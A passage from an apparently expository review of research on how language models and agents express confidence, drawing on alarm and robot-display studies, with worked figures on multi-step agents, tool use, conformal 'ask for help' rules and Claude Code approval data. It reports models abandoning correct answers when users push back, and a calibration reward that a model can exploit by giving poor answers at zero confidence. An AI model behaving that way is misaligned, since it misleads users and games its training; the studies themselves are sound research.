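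Context also affects how people respond to displays. In the radar experiment by Spain and Bliss, calling the aid advanced rather than obsolete raised false alarms by ten percentage points at the same 50% confidence. That is much larger than the effect of a greeting, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. People's reactions to a source's reputation and manner therefore don't justify dismissing the display research.

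Parallels are harder to find for a cue that depends on who is asking, since a cockpit alert doesn't change with the pilot's rank. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to several commercial models but varied the model's role, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. Under strict hierarchies, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers, while in a neutral conversation most used one of the two or neither.

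### "Are you sure?"

An operator who doubts an alarm can look at the engine readings, which are separate evidence, whereas a user who doubts a chatbot can ask the chatbot itself. Asking feels like a check, but it may produce only more text from the same source.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of how often models change their answers when challenged. They gave ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged each answer. Over five different challenges, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 points. They changed 27% of their answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

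When challenged, all ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but most started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4, the most accurate, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. About 88% of its first answers were right, so out of 1,000 answers it would have changed about 35 wrong ones and 92 right ones. A user who took a change as proof that the first answer was wrong would have been mistaken nearly three times in four. As a test for errors, the challenges had an AUROC of about 0.60.

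Those models are now several generations old. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, ran a more careful version on small open models, mostly from 2024, and separated what the user does (ask again, agree or object) from any answer the user supplies. When the user supplied an answer, the models switched to it, whether it was right or wrong. When the user only asked again or agreed, the models corrected almost none of their errors. A bare objection, such as "I think that's wrong", made the models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones.

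Qwen2.5-7B still had 81 wrong answers after being asked once to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it 75–95% of the time, but a user who already knows the answer doesn't need the model to provide it. Tran's request also told the model to keep its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which may partly explain why it persisted.

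Asking again is quick, so it could be worthwhile even if it seldom works. But suppose it finds 2 errors in 81. For Assistant B's doubtful answers, of which 42.5% are wrong at a loss of 4 minutes each, it would save

$$\tfrac{2}{81} \times 0.425 \times 240 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

per answer, which is hardly longer than it takes to type the question.

A follow-up can also change the stated confidence without changing the answer. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B stated less confidence as the user kept talking, both when its accuracy stayed the same and when the user had just supplied the right answer. The probability the model assigned to the wording of its answer often rose on the same turns. The drop in stated confidence improved the model's calibration, presumably because it had been overconfident. But a drop that happens whenever the user speaks doesn't help the user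 tell which answers are wrong. If a follow-up took 25 points off all of Assistant B's figures, "95%" would become "70%", and a user who checks every answer below 75% would start checking the best ones.

Tran found this pattern mainly in one small model, so it may not hold for the large models behind popular chatbots. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites some evidence of a similar problem elsewhere, from 2025 work by Kumaran and colleagues in which models were too confident in their first answer and then overreacted when someone contradicted them. A model's own earlier text may also change its confidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this effect from deference to the user and tests for it with follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree.

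Researchers have to distinguish giving in to a user from changing an answer for a good reason. For example, a model advising a tenant should change its answer when she adds that her contract is for a fixed term. According to *FIGS* (2026), at least one earlier test counted every change after a rebuttal as giving in to the user. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes a different standard, that stated confidence should stay calibrated throughout a conversation. A model could meet this standard and still give up correct answers under pressure, as long as it stated low confidence in the replacements.

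A developer could remove much of this difference from displays by estimating confidence outside the conversation and updating it only when the user adds a fact. The robot's estimate was already independent of the operator's opinion, because it came from 100 simulated trips. Users could still add facts, which is a real advantage over a display. An officer who has seen the same bag before has no way to enter that information into a baggage alarm.

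### Many claims in one answer

The robot's sentence was about one trip, but an answer about moving out might cover the notice period, the deposit, the final inspection and the law on each. The tenant can't check all of it, so she needs to know what to check first.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built an interface for this problem. U-Lens marks doubtful parts of a long answer, which can be a single word, a whole passage or the connection between two sentences. It ranks them in a side panel, and clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. For most of these parts, the ranking comes from a statistical model that uses signals such as token probabilities to estimate the chance $P_i$ that claim $i$ has factual support. The priority is then

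$$S_i = 1 - P_i$$

Mei and colleagues fitted the statistical model to about 7,000 pieces of text from 150 answers. A language model with web search had labelled each piece as supported or not.

Eighteen people then prepared an AI-written text for a teammate, using at most five checks. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

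| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims that had no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments, which understates the benefit of U-Lens. With U-Lens, participants judged about 3.6 of their five claims correctly, and nearly all of those claims contained errors, so they identified about 3.5 errors each. With the sentence labels, they judged about 3.1 claims correctly, but some of those contained no error, so they identified at most 3.1 errors each.

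The study has three weaknesses. An average of 1.75 wasted checks across 18 participants would make 31.5 checks in total, which is impossible, so Mei and colleagues probably left some people out of this analysis. A language model helped decide which claims were wrong, both in the test material and among the claims used to fit the ranking, and mistakes shared by the two sets would make U-Lens look better than it is. U-Lens also differed from the labels in its ranking, level of detail and explanations, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

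Some participants worried about the parts that U-Lens left unmarked. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Leaving unmarked text unchecked is reliance in the narrower sense used by alarm researchers. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many errors participants missed in the unmarked text.

Human-factors researchers have also studied displays with many uncertain items, such as the sonar returns that Fletcher and colleagues marked with rings. Each sonar return is a separate object on the screen, but in a text someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written texts, the participants highlighted single dates, whole paragraphs and pairs of sentences that contradicted each other.

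Claims in one answer also differ in how much they matter, and the U-Lens ranking doesn't account for this. Suppose the assistant has a 40% chance of being wrong about the year a tenancy law passed and a 10% chance of being wrong about the notice period. U-Lens would rank the year first, although only an error about the notice period could make the tenant pay an extra month's rent. By the checking rule, the tenant should rank claims by $(1 - p_i)L_i$, the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. Only she knows the losses, but in a conversation she can at least tell the assistant what she needs the answer for.

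### Doubt about what the user meant

The tenant asked how much notice "she must give", but people are often less precise. If she had written "How much notice for my flat?", the assistant might have told her how much notice the landlord must give. She could look that up, find that it was correct, and still move out on the wrong date because the assistant had answered a different question.

Poelitz and colleagues call doubt about which object a description refers to *referential uncertainty*. In their puzzle task, the person giving instructions sees the target pattern, and the model sees 24 pieces. Many of the pieces are alike, so "the pink spiral piece" may describe two of them. To measure the model's doubt, the researchers asked it how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

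Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, received recorded turns in which the instructions and the pieces were varied separately. Vague instructions made the models less certain, as they should. From the most specific wording to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' uncertainty rose from about that of an even guess among 4 pieces to about that of an even guess among 16.

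Surrounding the right piece with look-alikes raised errors from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated beliefs became hardly more spread out. The models often moved their confidence to one look-alike instead of dividing it between that piece and the right one. A hedge based on these beliefs would alert people to vague instructions but not to many of the mix-ups. It also wouldn't show which kind of doubt the model had, and the models seldom asked which piece the person meant.

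Showing people what the model had done worked better. Participants who could see the board accepted 30% of wrong placements and 65% of correct ones, so they made good decisions about 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those who read a precise description of the piece. They did about as well as participants who saw hedges that researchers had placed using the right answers. A chatbot can do something similar, without having to detect its own misunderstanding, by including its interpretation in the answer, as in "To end your tenancy, you must give your landlord one month's notice."

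Robot operators can have this problem too. A vehicle sent to "the hill" may set off for the wrong one, and a report that it is likely to reach its goal would then be accurate but useless. Experiments on displays rarely include such cases because the operator usually picks the goal on a map or the designer fixes it in advance. They are common when people describe their goals in free language. For premise 1, this means that the user of a language model often needs the option to explain again what she wants, which the display research mostly leaves out.

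### Whether models should express doubt as people do

If users treat a model as a conversation partner, perhaps the model should express doubt as a good partner would. Ulmer and colleagues call this *anthropomimetic*, or human-imitating, uncertainty.

1. People talk to language models in ordinary language, so they will treat them as human speakers to some extent, whatever designers do.
2. Listeners protect themselves against false claims by judging how reliable the speaker seems and how plausible the claim is.
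3. A human speaker's expressions of doubt help listeners do this, because each person uses them fairly consistently.
4. A language model's expressions of doubt help much less, because they change with the context and lean towards certainty. Users also often know too little to judge the claim itself.

Language models should express uncertainty as people do, by using each phrase consistently, adapting to the listener, choosing between words and numbers to suit the occasion, and explaining why they are unsure.

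The third premise needs some qualification. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and listeners allow for this. When a doctor calls deafness "possible", people judge it more likely than an equally common but milder condition that is also called "possible", apparently because they suspect the doctor of being tactful. A model that copied polite hedging would make its hedges harder to interpret, so it would have to imitate people selectively.

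Consistency is probably the most useful habit on the list, but the robot's five labels were more consistent than any speaker. Following the advice to imitate people in this respect would therefore make a language model more like a display. A conversation partner can explain doubt better than a display can. But extra text about an answer can make that answer more believable, so the explanation would have to be about the doubt itself, as it was on the cards in U-Lens.

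The main objection to human-like speech is that it invites trust the system hasn't earned. A person who says "I'm sure" puts her reputation at risk. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility after they proved wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of it. Listeners therefore have some reason to take a person's "I'm sure" seriously, but the same words from a language model carry no such risk. Friendly wording could add to this unearned trust, since greetings in the trivia game raised ratings of the agent's competence without making it more accurate.

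Ulmer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that they don't want to make models seem more human, and they warn that an agreeable tone can make users less vigilant. They reply that if people will treat models as human speakers anyway, clear expressions of doubt can limit the harm. This reply depends on the first premise, which is only that people will do so "to some extent". Designers can influence that extent, for example by leaving out the greeting while keeping the hedge.

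There is some evidence that human-like wording and expressed uncertainty affect reliance differently. Greetings slightly increased reliance, while the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested reduced it, even though "I'm not sure" sounds at least as human as "I'm happy to help". But the hedges were random, so the experiment couldn't show whether human-like wording helps people use accurate information. A better test would give everyone the same calibrated estimates, written as first-person sentences for half of the participants and as fixed labels beside the answer for the rest, and compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

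## Confidence in tasks of many steps

The tenant may ask an agent to find the contract in her e-mail, work out the notice period, write to the landlord and book a van. If the agent gets the notice period wrong, the letter may reach the landlord before she looks at it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until she acts on it.

Her position is now much closer to that of the unmanned vehicle's operator. Both supervise a system that acts for them and changes things as it goes, and neither can watch every move. They have to decide whether to start it, when to interrupt it and when to take over. For those decisions, they need a confidence cue about the whole job while they can still stop it.

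### From one step to fifty

Suppose the job takes 50 steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and the steps are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The agent could truthfully claim 98% confidence at every step and still fail nearly two jobs in three. To finish 90% of its jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

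Steps in real tasks are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. An agent may notice an error and repair it, for example by rewriting a program that fails to run. Errors also cluster, because a hard job tends to have many hard steps. In every row below, the agent makes an error on 2% of steps on average.

| What the 50 steps are like | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, and every error is fatal | 36% |
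| Independent, but the agent repairs half of its errors | 61% |
| Half of the jobs are easy (99.9% per step) and half are hard (96.1%) | 54% |

One early error can also spoil everything after it. If the agent opens last year's contract at step 3, it may do the remaining 47 steps correctly but with the wrong contract, and its confidence in each of those steps would be justified. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent chooses the wrong tool early and ends up highly confident in a wrong result.

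Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't give a reliable confidence for the whole task. Researchers have to ask the agent for its confidence in the whole task and compare that with how the task turned out.

### Confidence halfway through

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that search the web to answer obscure or expert-level questions. They used five models whose internals are public, allowed up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and had the agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

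| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Attempts below 80% confidence that went on to fail | 68% | 95% |
| Share of all failures that fell below 80% | 62% | 46% |

Only 31% of the attempts succeeded, so the agents were badly overconfident at both points. But by the end their confidence ranked the attempts well, whereas halfway through it hardly did. A user who stopped every attempt that was below 80% at the halfway point would have stopped a doomed one 68% of the time. Stopping attempts at random would have done nearly as well, since Li and colleagues put the average failure rate at 62%. (That doesn't quite match 31% success, presumably because the two averages weight the attempts differently.)

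Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one attempt, an agent was looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, at 70% and then 65% confidence, then switched to headmasters who taught Nobel laureates. It found the right man only after combining the two. Its early confidence seems to have been in leads that it later dropped. On the benchmark with the most switching, agents switched at least once in 87% of attempts and 8.5 times on average.

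If this explanation is right, early confidence should be more useful where changing direction is harder. Results on command-line programming tasks, where earlier commands leave files and changes behind, are consistent with this. Three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point, and they switched less often. But programming differs from web research in many other ways, and the comparison rests on only 89 tasks.

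Early AUROC can be low even if the agents overlooked nothing they could have known. If success depends on which page a later search happens to turn up, nobody could forecast it well at the halfway point. This doesn't justify the average confidence of 77%, because an agent can be uncertain about an attempt and still know that most attempts like it fail.

Li and colleagues recommend checking the agent's confidence at the end of a task and restarting if it is low. For the same number of steps, this gave more correct answers than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. The method suits web research because a failed search leaves nothing to undo. The tenant's agent can't take back a letter once it's sent, so a warning at the end would come too late.

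### Which tasks will fail and which attempts will fail

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, reports an apparently opposite result. He trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step, the model stated how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, and the training scored that estimate against the eventual outcome with the Brier rule. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

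Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as Hathidara points out. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that gave 5.7% as its confidence at every step would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

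The early steps give better evidence of a real gain. Over the first three steps, always stating the success rate would have scored 0.161, while the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157. Their AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

An agent can score well on calibration and AUROC by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't tell which attempts at a task are going wrong. Suppose it succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. It reports 90% confidence throughout every attempt at the easy task and 10% throughout every attempt at the hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But because it reports the same confidence in all ten attempts at the easy task, those reports can't identify the one that is going wrong.

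Hathidara measured the two abilities separately. For comparisons between whole tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps was already 0.83 before training and rose to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one of the four versions improved significantly. For comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant change. The clearest gain was at the first step, before any feedback from the simulation, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent recognized sooner which tasks it was likely to fail.

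The comparison within tasks is imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at telling its successful attempts from its failed ones in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Training can correct an agent's overall level of confidence and help it recognize hard tasks early. But neither study gives a user much reason to interrupt an attempt because the agent's confidence has dropped. The tenant could use an early confidence figure to decide whether to give the agent the job, and a late one to decide whether to accept the result.

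Someone watching an agent might also judge an attempt by how long it has run. Over whole attempts, a rule that ignored confidence and treated each further step as a worse sign ranked steps better than the trained agents' confidence did, because failing attempts run longer.

### A forecast before the robot sets off

Robot researchers have tested the first of these uses with people. The sentence about the green robot was a forecast for the whole trip. The operator received it before the trip began and had to decide how much of the driving to hand over to the robot.

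Conlon and colleagues drew some participants' sentences at random and also varied how the robot drove. For some participants the robot followed its planned route, and for others it made a random move about half of the time. Nobody told participants which robot they had. Each participant did about eight tasks, half with the sentence and half without.

Participants did more of the driving themselves when the sentence said "bad" or "very bad" than when it said "fair" or better. They tended to do this even when the sentence was inaccurate. Participants also called off more tasks when they saw a report, which may explain part of the drop in failures with accurate sentences. Calling off a task lost them points, but fewer than failing it. Conlon and colleagues don't report the points that participants earned, which would settle how much the sentence helped.

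The "accurate" sentences would also have overstated how well the robot that made random moves could drive, because the simulations, according to the description of the method, always used the planned route. This may have hidden some of the benefit of an honest forecast. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an agent by testing one version and releasing another.

Trust did not rise significantly in this experiment, but *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports that such self-assessments increased trust in a navigation task.

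Conlon and colleagues warn that a forecast made at the start of a longer or more complex task can quickly become outdated. For example, if a vehicle drives into debris, its trip no longer matches the one it simulated. Language-model agents have the same problem, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that just asking the agent for a new forecast halfway through won't solve it.

Most agents also cannot rehearse their tasks. The robot's software could simulate 100 trips without losing a vehicle, but an agent writing to a landlord cannot send 100 trial letters. Web research is an exception, because an agent can repeat a search without consequences. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and measured how far the answers agreed. For the two models they tested this way, agreement usually ranked attempts slightly worse than the agent's own final confidence did, and it required eight runs instead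 of one.

### How tools change an agent's confidence

An agent's confidence also depends on what its tools return. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools it was only told to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. The tools were a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs short programs, for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

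| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools' feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search engine returns a page of results whether or not they answer the question. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched.

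This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model never used search for mathematics or code for the factual questions. Even if the model was "less overconfident", 87% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong. Lower confidence in wrong answers helps the user only if confidence in right answers falls less.

The tenant's agent relies mostly on search. It may find the wrong contract in her e-mail, and no error message will appear.

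Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. With the smallest model, the reward that adds a point for a correct answer to the Brier score cut ECE on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. This reward gives 0 to any answer stated with 0% confidence, whether right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid a negative reward by giving poor answers and stating 0% confidence in them.

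Their replacement keeps the two apart. If $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$\text{right: } 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big), \qquad \text{wrong: } -\beta_2 q^2$$

A right answer now receives a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. If the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. With this reward, the smallest model kept its accuracy of 46%, but its ECE fell only to 0.30. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the same trade-off may not arise in the much larger models behind commercial agents.

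### Reading confidence from the whole run

A developer can also estimate confidence from the record of what the agent did, rather than from its statements. Zhang, Xiong and Wu call their version *holistic trajectory calibration*. It uses 48 numbers to summarize the probabilities of the tokens that the agent produced at every step. Some describe how those probabilities change from step to step and how much they vary within a step. Others cover the first and last steps, or simple facts such as the number of steps. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to past runs, then weights these numbers to estimate the chance of success.

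| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The gain in calibration is less impressive than it looks. The regression was fitted to data on how often the agent succeeds on such questions, which the agent itself did not have, so the regression's average confidence was bound to be about right. AUROC is the fairer comparison, and it barely changed on the hardest benchmark.

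The stated confidence in this table is also much less informative than in the study by Li and colleagues, whose agents reached final AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 on text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The two studies used different models and agent software. A developer therefore can't assume that one agent's final confidence will be useful just because another's was.

Like the green robot's sentence, the estimate comes from a separate program that an engineer can inspect and correct. The method also needs little data. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on sets of only 100 to 400 runs and found theirs steadier than neural networks. However, it needs token probabilities, and as tested it scores a run only after the run ends.

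### Asking instead of stating doubt

Unlike an alarm, an agent that is unsure can stop and ask the user a question. The user then knows what the agent is unsure about and has something specific to do.

The difficulty is deciding when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a rule for making this decision in a robot with a language-model planner. For each instruction, the model lists four possible next actions, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

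The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Suppose the designers want the right action to be among those kept at least 80% of the time, and have nine past situations in which they know what it was. The model gave the right action these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 10%

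The method takes the eighth of these, 30%, as the threshold. If the new situation is of the same kind as the old ones, the probability of its right action is equally likely to land in any of ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the probability is at least 30%, so the robot keeps the right action.

Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and a person says, "Place the bowl in the microwave." The model gives 48% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal bowl, and little to anything else. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one she means. If she had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that action 85%, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

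The method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If they are poor, the threshold is low, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues report that the method needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives in their experiments.

The guarantee does depend on several other things:

- New situations must come from the same mix as the past ones. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop.
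- The person must choose correctly whenever the right action is among the options, and the robot must carry it out properly.
- The past cases must be numerous enough. With only nine, an unlucky set could leave the true rate below 50%, so Ren and colleagues used 400 and set a stricter threshold to allow for bad luck.

The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those on which the robot asks for help. If the robot asks on half of its tasks and always succeeds on those, it can fail on 40% of the tasks it does alone and still reach 80% overall. A user who hears no question should not conclude that the robot is 80% likely to be right.

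If each step were calibrated separately, the chance of an error would still build up over a task of 50 steps. Each step also changes what the robot sees next, so the situations are no longer independent draws. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each past task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action at any step, and use the resulting threshold at every step of a new task. The guarantee then covers the complete task. However, the robot asks more questions, because the lowest of 50 probabilities will usually be well below a typical one, and a low threshold lets more options through.

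### What people do after they have answered

KnowNo assumes that people answer questions correctly, and it does not cover what happens after they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how people treat an assistant's work after answering its questions.

They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three fixed requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. It then gave all participants a plan, which they could accept or send back for changes. Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke one of the requirements. For instance, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one that suited her answer but would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

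| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant did not change. They also accepted more plans of both kinds. In terms of signal detection theory, the questions shifted their criterion toward accepting plans but did little to improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the two kinds apart ($d'$ was about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them).

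Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant used the answers to tailor the plan, while people who got no questions received an arbitrary choice between two options and had more reason to ask for changes. But that can't explain why people who answered questions accepted a plan more often when its error was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They also pointed out errors in those parts less often (23% of cases, against 37% elsewhere). They seem to have taken the assistant's questions about their preferences as a sign that it had dealt with the rest of that topic.

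The setting was artificial, since two plans in three were wrong and accepting a bad one had no consequences. Still, the result matters for agents that ask before they act. If the tenant's agent asks whether she wants to move in the middle or at the end of the month, and then writes a letter with the date she chose, she may be less likely to notice that the date is too early for her notice period.

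### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Usage records show how closely users supervise agents, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default the agent asked permission for each action, but users could approve all actions in advance. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%.

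The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, though people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start.

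The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can tell hard tasks from easy ones, as Hathidara's agents already could. The pattern doesn't show that the agent stops at the right moment within a task. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic used Claude itself to classify the reasons, and couldn't inspect the underlying conversations by hand.

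A request for permission is a poor confidence cue because it looks the same whether the action is routine or disastrous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and a careful reading took 10 seconds, a user would spend nearly three hours reading requests to catch each dangerous one.

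Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like the cry-wolf effect. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often.

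Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. This hit rate doesn't show how often a block is justified, and the company had an interest in defending its product change.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans must reflect differences in taste rather than errors. But users are asked to approve plans less often, and a plan describes what the agent intends to do for the whole job before it has done anything.

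An agent could also ask the user to check its work only before actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's earlier sample of about a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The tenant's agent could then search her e-mail, read the contract and draft the letter without interrupting her, and stop only before sending it, to show her the date and the clause that the date came from.
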